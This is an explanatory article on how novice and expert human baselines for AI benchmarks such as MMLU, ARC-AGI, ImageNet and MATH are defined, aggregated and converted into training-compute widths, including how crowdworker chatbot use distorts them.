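# Who Counts as Novice and Expert in AI Benchmark Human Baselines

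## Human baselines, training compute and the width of the human range

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, a score that people obtained on the same test or that someone has estimated for them. Without a reference point like this, readers can't tell whether a score of 60% on a set of chemistry questions is poor or remarkable.

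A single baseline shows only whether a model scores above or below it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that language models reach "superhuman" performance on many benchmarks, meaning only that they beat average human accuracy. Describing a range of human skill takes at least two baselines, a lower and an upper, usually labelled novice and expert. These labels have no fixed meaning. The novice on one test may be a member of the public who signed up online, and on another a scientist with a doctorate in a different field from the one tested.

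A ten-point gap between novice and expert scores represents a different amount of skill on an easy test than on a hard one. Analysts who want a common unit therefore measure the gap in training compute. They define the width of the human range as how much more compute it takes to train a model that matches the experts than one that matches the novices.

Forecasters care about the width of the human range because it helps determine how long AI will take to go from ordinary to top human performance. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a simple version of the reasoning. If AI took two years to climb from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, and automated research then delivered five years' worth of progress at the old rate, AI would advance by another two and a half times that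 gap. If the first climb had taken one year, AI would advance by five times the gap.

Some forecasts also use human baselines directly. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places nine tiers of people, from "Average Human" to committees of specialists, on the same scales as AI models and extrapolates the models' trend to each tier. On its scale for abstract puzzles, it projects that the best models will reach the "Domain Expert" tier by spring 2027 and the "Top Performer" tier by mid-2028. But four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human tiers slightly differently, which alone moved the dates by a few months to years. The tiers rest on limited human data, and the lab says better human baselines are the best way to make the forecasts more precise.

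### Training compute and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, a standard estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

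An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP is one OOM, and a doubling is about 0.3. Kearns estimates that language models' training compute has grown by one OOM every 1.2 years since 2017, when the Transformer design that nearly all of them now use appeared, compared with one every five years before that.

A scaling curve is a fitted line or S-curve that relates benchmark score to the logarithm of training compute. It is related to the better-known neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's ability to predict the next word improves with scale along a power law. Benchmark scores follow a different pattern because they must stay between 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats them as roughly S-shaped in both compute and time. For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute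 for LLMs* (2025) also fits pass rates with an S-curve in log compute, after a power law proved less stable.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same score with less computation. Effective compute therefore counts both the raw FLOP used and the extra FLOP that would have been needed for the same gain without the new algorithms. Redwood Research estimates that the field's effective compute grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. At that pace, a human range 3 OOMs wide takes two and a half years to cross, and one 5 OOMs wide takes a little over four.

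### The width formula

Where the scaling curve is close to straight, the calculation is a division:

width in OOMs = (expert score − novice score) ÷ slope in percentage points per OOM

On a hypothetical benchmark where novices score 30 points below experts and models gain 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, the human range is 30 ÷ 10 = 3 orders of magnitude wide. The model that matches the experts therefore used 1,000 times the compute of the model that matches the novices. This estimate depends on which people are tested, since they determine the 30-point gap, and on which models are included in the fit, since they determine the 10-point gain.

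The straight line fails near the ends of the scale. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing, and this is the test's chance floor. With a floor *c*, the S-curve is

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*x* − *m*)))

where *p* is the score, *x* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, *m* is the point at which the curve is halfway up, and *a* is its steepness. Two steps turn this back into a straight line. The first removes the guessing, *q* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), so that a score at the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. The second takes the log-odds, *L* = ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)). Since *L* equals *a*(*x* − *m*), it rises by the same amount with every OOM, and

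width in OOMs = (*L* of the experts − *L* of the novices) ÷ *a*

Suppose the invented benchmark has four options and its curve rises 10 points per OOM at its steepest, which makes *a* about 0.53. The width of the same 30-point gap then depends on where it sits on the curve.

| Novice score | Expert score | Width, straight line | Width, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 58% | 3.0 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs |
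| 47.5% | 77.5% | 3.0 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs |
| 65% | 95% | 3.0 OOMs | 4.7 OOMs |

Each percentage point takes more compute to gain near the floor or ceiling of a benchmark, because the curve is flat there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training and performance, says of its own index that a wide range of capability corresponds to a similar score near 0% and 100%. A small error in a human baseline near either end therefore causes a large error in the width. Raising the novice score in the first row from 28% to 31% reduces the width by 1.4 OOMs, and raising the expert score in the last row from 95% to 98% increases it by 1.8. In the middle of the curve, a three-point change shifts the width by about 0.3 OOMs.

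The formula breaks down at the floor because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Real people do score this low. The "Skilled Generalist" tier in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions on which guessing yields 25%. Anyone who wants a width from such a baseline has to substitute a score slightly above chance, and the result depends on how far above chance that score is. Ho and colleagues point out that faulty questions can also hold the best achievable score below 100%. If the real ceiling is known, it can replace the 1 in *q* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), but an expert who scores 95% when the ceiling is 95% then has no finite place on the curve.

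Benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, regardless of who takes them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. If one group of people scored 20% and another scored 80%, the gap between them in index points would therefore be nearly three times as large on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

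### Epoch AI's two slopes

Estimating the width of the human range on a real benchmark requires a measured slope, and Epoch AI has published two suitable ones. On GPQA Diamond, scores rise by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase (one order of magnitude, or OOM) in training compute once models are past 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that level, most models struggle to beat guessing, and some do worse because they fail to follow the question format. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard problems from high-school mathematics competitions, scores rise by around 17 points per OOM, though Epoch AI calls the trend "much noisier". By the straight-line formula, a ten-point difference between two human samples is worth about 0.8 OOMs on GPQA Diamond and 0.6 on MATH Level 5.

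Both slopes come from comparing finished models from different developers, not from training one recipe at several sizes. Much of the compute data is also missing or rough. Epoch AI's table of GPQA Diamond results has no compute figure for more than half of its entries, including GPT-4o and every Claude and Gemini model. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a spread of about 0.7 OOMs. The figure for the Chinese model GLM-4 rests on a speculative parameter count and could be off by an OOM in either direction.

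Models scatter widely around the trends. Llama 3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came out five months apart in 2024, and both were trained with an estimated compute of just under 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5 they scored 22% and 58%, respectively. At the trend's 17 points per OOM, that 36-point gap corresponds to more than 2 OOMs of compute. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute of the mid-2023 GPT-4, which scored 33%.

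Most of this comes from better algorithms and data, which probably bias the slope as well as making it less precise. Later models tend to be both larger and better built, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the gains from better algorithms and data to compute. Ho and colleagues found this problem on their own combined capability scale. Within families of models that share a training recipe (Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of log compute, compared with 0.22 across all models with compute estimates. If Epoch AI's slopes are too steep by the same proportion, widths calculated from them are about a quarter too narrow, and a nominal 3 OOMs should be nearer 4. This correction is uncertain because it relies on three families of four models each, whose individual slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Small, recent, efficient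 models in Epoch AI's sample also have the opposite effect, flattening the slope by raising the low-compute end of the line.

The curve also moves over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range across their model families from no change to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a faster rate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025, compared with about 3 times in older work on 2012–2023. Even the sixfold rate shifts the whole curve by nearly 0.8 OOMs a year. If the shift is the same at every score, the width of the human range doesn't change, because both ends move together. But if an analyst takes the novice point from a 2023 model and the expert point from a 2025 model, the result mixes compute with two years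 of better methods and is at best a width in effective compute.

Reasoning training has further complicated the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores. Since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through long chains of steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-curve to OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much pre-training compute (the compute used for the initial training on text) GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is roughly nine times as much, although o1 probably used under 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Part of the gain comes from the far greater computation such models use on each answer. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain in Anthropic's Claude models to this longer thinking, and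 it describes all these estimates as highly uncertain.

The two published trends leave out o1 and many other top performers because they lack compute estimates, and this matters most at the expert end. Among models with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table, Llama 3.1-405B scores highest, at 51%. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses 81% as the specialists' score on the same questions and 95% as the best score any model has reached. An estimate of the human range's width that extends to specialists therefore depends on a part of the curve where the fit has little data.

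### What defines a human baseline

The numerator of the formula is one human score minus another. Each score depends on several decisions, and benchmark reports often mention only a few of them.

Crowdworkers are people whom researchers recruit and pay per task through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. A convenience sample consists of people who were at hand, such as students, colleagues or the benchmark's own authors. In-field specialists answer questions from the discipline in which they trained or work. Out-of-field PhDs have a doctorate, or are working towards one, and answer questions from a different discipline; a benchmark can present them as its novices even though few members of the public know as much. Some developers test no one and instead work out a baseline from exam statistics. Such a baseline depends on the reference population, the group against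 which an exam body calculates a percentile. For example, the 90th percentile of all candidates is a lower score than the 90th percentile of those who passed.

A human baseline also depends on how many people are tested, what they are paid and the conditions they work under. If one person with a true success rate of 60% answers 100 questions, luck will typically move their score by up to about five points in either direction. That is half an order of magnitude of training compute if each order of magnitude adds 10 points, and differences between people add more variation. Pay and bonuses affect who signs up and how hard they try. A time limit or a ban on web search can lower a score without any change in what the person knows.

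Two reporting guides cover much of this list. The more general one, *Human participants in AI research* (2023), recommends that researchers publish the recruitment source, the sampling method and the pay, including bonuses and the minimum hourly rate. It warns that convenience samples save money but generalise less well. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how they recruited participants, how much time they allowed, how much time participants took and which tools participants had. They should also justify summarising the human scores with anything other than the mean, unless they use the same measure for the model.

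That last requirement concerns the aggregation rule, which turns individual answers into one human score. If three people each solve 60% of a benchmark's problems and their failures are independent, their average is 60%. A majority vote, which counts a problem as solved when at least two of them solve it, gives 65%. Counting a problem as solved when anyone solves it gives 94%. At 10 points per OOM, the gap between the average and the 94% score is a difference of 3.4 OOMs for the same three people, more than the distance between novice and expert in the invented example. Real people tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the gap is normally smaller.

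## Crowdworkers and members of the public

Benchmark developers who want a score for ordinary people often pay workers online to do the tasks. On Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a researcher posts a task with a price, and registered workers decide whether to take it. Because the price is per task, any hourly wage is an estimate that depends on how fast people work.

Most researchers then restrict who can take part. The lightest check is a worker's record on the platform. For ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, workers had to be in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, have completed at least 50 earlier tasks and have had 95% of their work accepted. Other developers add a qualification test. For RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, candidates read the guidelines, answered 20 practice questions and needed at least 65% to continue. Both examples come from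 *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), an audit of human baselines for natural language understanding (NLU).

Some researchers also include very easy questions to catch people who aren't trying. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), a study of abstract puzzles that recruited on both platforms, gave each participant a few extremely simple puzzles as attention checks. The researchers used these puzzles to decide whom to exclude and didn't count them in the reported accuracy.

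Screening changes which people a human baseline represents. For six of the ten tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark, workers could contribute to the baseline only if they scored at or above the median in a training round on the same task. A reader who treats these workers as random members of the public will therefore overestimate how well the public would do.

### MMLU's "unspecialized humans"

The best-known crowdworker score is for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that "unspecialized humans" from Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5% of the questions right. It compares this with an estimate of about 89.8% for experts, based mostly on exam statistics.

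The paragraph that presents the 34.5% doesn't give the number of workers, their pay, the time they had or any rule against looking things up. It also doesn't explain how their answers were combined into one score. MMLU has more than 14,000 test questions, so the workers may have seen only a small part of it. Without these details, readers can't calculate an error margin for the figure.

An error margin would be useful because the score is only 9.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The previous section's correction for guessing implies that the workers knew the answers to about 13% of the questions. If their true score were 30%, the human range would be about 1.3 orders of magnitude wider on the invented four-option curve from that section.

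Language models had already passed the crowdworkers when MMLU was published. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model, scored 43.9% with 175 billion parameters. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, scored 26%, which is no better than guessing. The crowdworkers' score, which is MMLU's novice baseline, therefore falls between the scores of two sizes of the same model.

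### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

SuperGLUE combines ten tests of English language understanding. In SQuAD, people or models must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph, and the second version adds questions that can't be answered from the paragraph. At the time of the 2023 audit, the best models outscored the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

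Pay for these baselines varied more than sixfold. ReCoRD's developers recruited 2,257 Mechanical Turk workers at an average of $3.60 an hour. SQuAD's developers paid $9 an hour for the first version and told workers to spend about 24 seconds per question. For the second version, they paid $10.50 an hour and told workers to spend about one minute per question. RTE's annotators earned $17 an hour for the main task and $7.60 for training. SuperGLUE's developers collected the baselines for the remaining six tasks themselves and paid $23.75 an hour. Four native speakers provided the MultiRC baseline by answering questions that draw on several sentences of a text, but their pay is unknown.

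These rates are documented, but the audit's claims about their effects are conjecture. Declerck and colleagues write that low wages "may have contributed" to weak human scores, that $3.60 an hour "could be" one reason why models beat people so clearly on ReCoRD, and that the unknown pay "might explain" the 18.2% human error rate on MultiRC. They did not pay two groups differently for the same task, and the tasks also differ in difficulty, screening and scoring, so their data can't isolate the effect of pay. For example, people scored higher on ReCoRD at $3.60 an hour (91.7%) than on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, at $23.75 (89.0%). A later section covers experiments that vary pay on a single task, which can settle the question.

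The audit's finding about test sets is firmer. On most SuperGLUE tasks, models answered the full test set while people answered only a sample of it. The sample was 500 of 3,000 questions on RTE, 300 of 1,400 on WiC (which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences), and 100 per task on the six tasks where SuperGLUE's developers collected the human answers themselves. On BoolQ, those 100 questions were 3% of the test set. People scored 89% on them, with a standard error of about three points from sampling alone. The best model in the audit scored 92.4%, so its lead over people was barely larger than one standard error.

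The aggregation rule also varied by task. For RTE and the six tasks SuperGLUE ran itself, the human answer was the majority vote of five workers, and for MultiRC it was the majority vote of four. WiC averaged the individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%, and reported 80%. The first version of SQuAD took one worker's answer to each question as the human prediction and compared it with the other workers' answers, a method the audit considers likely to underestimate human performance.

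Wrong answer keys can also lower human scores. In one BoolQ item that the audit reprints, the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is "true". A careful reader is marked wrong, while a model trained on thousands of similar items may pick up statistical quirks that lead it to the official answer.

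### How the aggregation rule moves the score

HellaSwag, a 2019 test in which the reader picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, has a human score of 95.6%. That score comes from a majority vote, so it describes a group's accuracy. Five voters who were each right 82% of the time would reach it if their mistakes were independent. Real people's mistakes overlap, so the typical individual probably scores above 82% but below 95.6%.

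An average is less precise when few people take the test. SimpleBench, a set of questions about everyday situations meant to be easy for people, takes its human baseline from nine participants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine people would have a standard error of more than three points.

The clearest evidence on aggregation comes from ARC-AGI, because researchers have published several human scores for the same puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then draw the correct output for a new grid. The puzzles require no specialised knowledge or language.

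*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers on all 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The study recruited them through CloudResearch, which vets Mechanical Turk workers, and required each person to solve a tutorial puzzle and pass a comprehension quiz with unlimited retakes. Most workers then received five random puzzles. They earned $10, plus $1 if they solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution adequately. Sessions averaged 23 minutes for the easier training set and 29 for the harder evaluation set, so the $10 came to roughly $26 and $21 an hour.

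With three attempts per puzzle, the workers averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. The figure of about 77% sometimes cited as human performance on ARC-AGI-1 therefore applies only to the training set, which is the easier half of the public puzzles. An earlier study reported 83.8%, but it used only 40 training puzzles.

Many workers also quit early, including 242 of 946 on the evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues simulated the missing answers. The evaluation average would be 55.9% if the dropouts had failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all, a difference of 13 points from this assumption alone. Individual scores varied much more. A third of the workers solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and one in six solved none.

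In the same data, about ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles had at least one solver. LeGris and colleagues treat this figure as a measure of competence, meaning what people can do in principle, and describe the average as how a paid Mechanical Turk worker "will typically do at the given pay rate".

The 98% often given as the human score on ARC-AGI-1 is the higher of two individual scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people tried the 100 private puzzles used for competitions and scored 97% and 98%. Nothing indicates that they were typical members of the public. The 64.2%, by contrast, is an average across hundreds of people on a different set of puzzles.

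When OpenAI previewed its o3 model in late 2024, a cheaper configuration scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and a more expensive one scored 88%. Both scores are above the crowdworker average but below the 98% human baseline, so whether o3 had passed human performance depends on the baseline.

Analysts can't reliably use the historical trend in ARC-AGI-1 scores to convert the 34-point gap between those two baselines into training compute. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up their base language models more than 10,000-fold, while the best score rose only from 20% to about 34%. The 2020 record came from a program-search method, not a language model. The later jump to 76% and 88% came with very high computation per answer, at an estimated cost of $200 to $20,000 per puzzle.

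### ARC-AGI-2 and the listed 100%

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested people itself for the second version. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 participants worked alone on computers in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. The developers describe them as non-experts from the general public.

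Their answers also decided which puzzles went into the benchmark. A candidate puzzle could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one part of it, within two attempts. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, its results table listed a "human panel" at 100% and a separate average of 60%. The 100% follows from the selection rule, because the developers had removed every puzzle that would have lowered it, and no individual needs to have scored that high.

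A fairly weak group can meet this standard. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report*, nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. If nine people each had an independent 53% chance of solving every puzzle, about 99% of puzzles would have at least two solvers. Some very hard puzzles also pass the filter by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

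The launch table also scores the two benchmarks inconsistently. Its "at least 2 humans" row lists 100% for ARC-AGI-2 and 98% for ARC-AGI-1, but the 98% is one person's score. The two people who tested the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles reportedly solved all 100 between them, so both must have solved the same 95. Under the rule used for ARC-AGI-2, the comparable figure would be 95%. The table also lists an average of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and describes its scores as based on two attempts, but 64.2% is H-ARC's three-attempt result. With two attempts, the crowdworkers averaged 60.2%, almost the same as the 60% listed for ARC-AGI-2.

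The 60% average is also uncertain, and the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that it is too high. The post estimates from a bar chart that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to score AI models. That gives 53% with nine people per puzzle and 48% with ten. The estimate is rough because it relies on a bar chart and an average number of testers, but it applies to the same puzzles as the models' scores. The higher averages in the technical paper also cover other puzzles, including many easy ones in the public training set.

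| Benchmark | People tested | How the score was calculated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Mechanical Turk workers | Average, one attempt | 47.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Mechanical Turk workers | Average, three attempts | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Mechanical Turk workers | Solved by anyone, three attempts | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, private | Two testers | Better individual score | 98% |
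| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Paid participants, in person | Average, recalculated from the chart | 48–53% |
| ARC-AGI-2, launch table | Paid participants, in person | Average | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, all candidate puzzles | Paid participants, in person | Share of attempts that succeeded | 62% |
| ARC-AGI-2, after selection | Paid participants, in person | Average success rate per puzzle | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation sets | Paid participants, in person | Solved by at least two people | 100% |

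The testing conditions may have lowered the averages. The LessWrong author points out that people who have 90 minutes and are paid $5 per solution earn the most by skipping hard puzzles. Chollet and colleagues counted a puzzle as attempted once someone had viewed it for more than five seconds, so a quick skip usually counted as a failure. The author also suspects that some puzzles have more than one valid answer, in which case even a perfect solver would sometimes miss the intended one. Neither effect has been measured.

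According to the LessWrong post, models have passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, about level with the recalculated average. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, above every average in the table and below only the 100% human baseline that the selection rule guarantees.

The LessWrong author notes that ARC Prize appears to call the same participants "STEM professionals" elsewhere, which would put them closer to experts than to the public. The label may matter less than usual on these puzzles, because Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, technical experience, mathematical background or any other trait participants reported. The gap between low and high human baselines on ARC-AGI-2 therefore comes mostly from the aggregation rule.

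ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who received about $130 plus $5 per game solved. ARC Prize calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people beat each game. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

The games' scoring also uses a human baseline, comparing how many actions a model needs with how many a person needed. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, then switched to the median player because one lucky run could set an unreachable standard. The switch and a higher cap on each level's score together raised scores by only about half a point.

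*ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 puzzles that rely on analogies, reports both kinds of score. People averaged 69%, and at least two people solved each of 192 puzzles (96%). *ARCANA* keeps the other eight, including one based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of six participants knew the law and solved that puzzle. Deleting the eight would have raised the second score to 100% without anyone doing better.

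### When crowdworkers ask a chatbot

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people taking tests online have been able to paste the questions into a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms, accepting only US workers with more than 98% of their past work approved. Its detection methods flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model. The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together or were the same person.

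Larger studies give lower but widely varying numbers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that earlier estimates of chatbot use range from 0% to 35%, and that some came from tasks chosen because workers were likely to use chatbots on them. The study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific submissions. Its main result is that assisted submissions are rare and come mostly from a small group of workers.

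Fully automated AI agents that pose as people are a separate problem, and the evidence on how common they are conflicts. The same study estimates that they are at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its AI-detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who consulted a chatbot, which would explain some of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

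Copying and pasting is easier to detect, but it is weaker evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may only have moved their own text around.

Attention checks offer little protection. The researcher Westwood built an AI agent that passed both his attention check and his tests for AI. Requiring a high approval rate doesn't help much either, since the Mechanical Turk workers in *A Penny for Your Prompts* all met a 98% threshold.

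The effect on a benchmark's novice score depends on how well the chatbot does on the test. Suppose that unaided novices would score 34.5% on a four-option exam like MMLU, that a chatbot scores 90%, and that workers who use it paste in every question. The measured novice score is then an average of the two, weighted by the share of workers who use the chatbot. The table shows the result for three such shares: the Prolific figure from *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the top of the range of earlier estimates, and the Mechanical Turk figure. The last column uses the invented curve from the previous section.

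| Share of workers using a chatbot | Measured "novice" score | Reduction in the width of the human range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | none |
| 8% | 39% | 0.9 OOMs |
| 35% | 54% | 2.8 OOMs |
| 83.7% | 81% | 5.7 OOMs |

Even the lowest of these shares would reduce the width by almost an order of magnitude, because the novice score lies on the flat part of the curve. A higher novice score would also make models look weaker compared with people, although part of that score would come from the models.

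Crowdworkers who use chatbots lower the human average on tests where chatbots do worse than people. Chatbot use would have had this effect in H-ARC, because its data come from 2024 or earlier, when the best language-model systems in its comparison scored at most 42% on the evaluation puzzles. The workers also had to draw their answers cell by cell in a special interface, which makes pasting harder, and the published data include a record of every step. MMLU's 34.5% human average dates from 2020, so ChatGPT can't have affected it, but anyone who repeated the test on Mechanical Turk today would have to prove that the answers came from people.

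Testing people in person largely avoids the problem but costs much more. ARC Prize said its human testing for ARC-AGI-2 cost $17 per puzzle, partly because only 70% of registrants turned up. The H-ARC workers received $2 per puzzle.

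## Students and other convenience samples

Developers often use convenience samples instead of crowdworkers when they want to see who is answering and how. These samples are usually tiny. Several widely quoted human baselines come from fewer than ten people, and some from only one.

### ImageNet's two annotators

The practice is older than today's language models. From 2010, researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in an annual competition for image classifiers. Each program had five guesses to identify the object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, and an image counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

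For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues tested how well people could classify photographs. Their interface showed each photograph beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example images per category. Untrained people struggled, most often because they didn't know that the right category was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images and had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 test images. The other practised on 100 and had an error rate of 12.0% on 258. At the average pace of about one image a minute, the first practised for roughly eight hours and the second for under two.

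The 5.1% error rate came to be treated as "human level". In early 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported a classifier with an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first to surpass human-level performance. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, but the annotator's score had a standard error of about 0.6 points from image sampling alone. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's web page for the labelling interface attributes the 5.1% to "our best annotators", although only one person achieved it.

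AI would have reached human level sooner if the second annotator had become the standard. The competition's winning error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Classifiers passed the second annotator in 2013 and the first in early 2015. If the second annotator is treated as the novice and the first as the expert, AI crossed the human range in little more than a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* draws on the same experiment.

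Russakovsky and colleagues call both annotators experts, but the word describes familiarity with the category list, not knowledge of the objects. Of the first annotator's 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar things, such as dog breeds, and 18 from not thinking of the right category. Specialists could avoid many of the confusions, and more practice would reduce the oversights. Without either kind of error, the annotator's error rate would fall to 2.0%. Pooling the two annotators' answers gives a similar rate of 2.4%, since at least one of them was right on all but five of the 204 images that both labelled.

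Faulty labels make the 5.1% harder to interpret. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 5 of the 1,500 images, but they checked only images that the annotator or the classifier got wrong, so they would have missed any wrong label that both matched. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) re-examined ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from those 1,500, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images fitted more than one category. The two annotators in the human baseline had practised on validation images, so they may have learned some of the labellers' habits along with the categories.

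### The six students behind MATH

The full MATH benchmark has 12,500 competition problems. To measure human performance, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave six university students 20 problems drawn at random from the test set. The students had one hour and had to calculate by hand. The last column of the table gives the true success rates compatible with each score at 95% confidence, accounting only for chance in which problems were drawn.

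| Participant | Solved, out of 20 | Score | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics | 8 | 40% | 19–64% |
| Student ambivalent about mathematics | 13 | 65% | 41–85% |
| Student who likes mathematics | 14 | 70% | 46–88% |
| Another student who likes mathematics | 15 | 75% | 51–91% |
| Student with a perfect score on the AMC 10 contest who attended the US national olympiad several times | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |
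| Three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |

The introduction to the MATH paper mentions only the PhD student's 40% and the medallist's 90%, and these became the reference points. With the other four students included, the average was 72%, much closer to the medallist's score than to the PhD student's, so the lower reference point is unrepresentative of the group.

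A human range defined by the lowest and highest scores in a group also depends on how many people took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of a hundred people is typically about twice the gap for six. Hendrycks and colleagues could have widened MATH's human range by testing more students.

The upper score also reflects the testing conditions. Participants had one hour for 20 problems, or three minutes per problem, and the medallist's two mistakes were small arithmetic slips that a calculator might have prevented. Hendrycks and colleagues add that experts could in theory reach 100% with enough time.

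In 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported model scores between 3.0% and 6.9%. Extending the trend in model size, it estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which was one student's score. Three years later, Qwen2.5-72B passed 40% on the hardest level of MATH with about 72 billion parameters.

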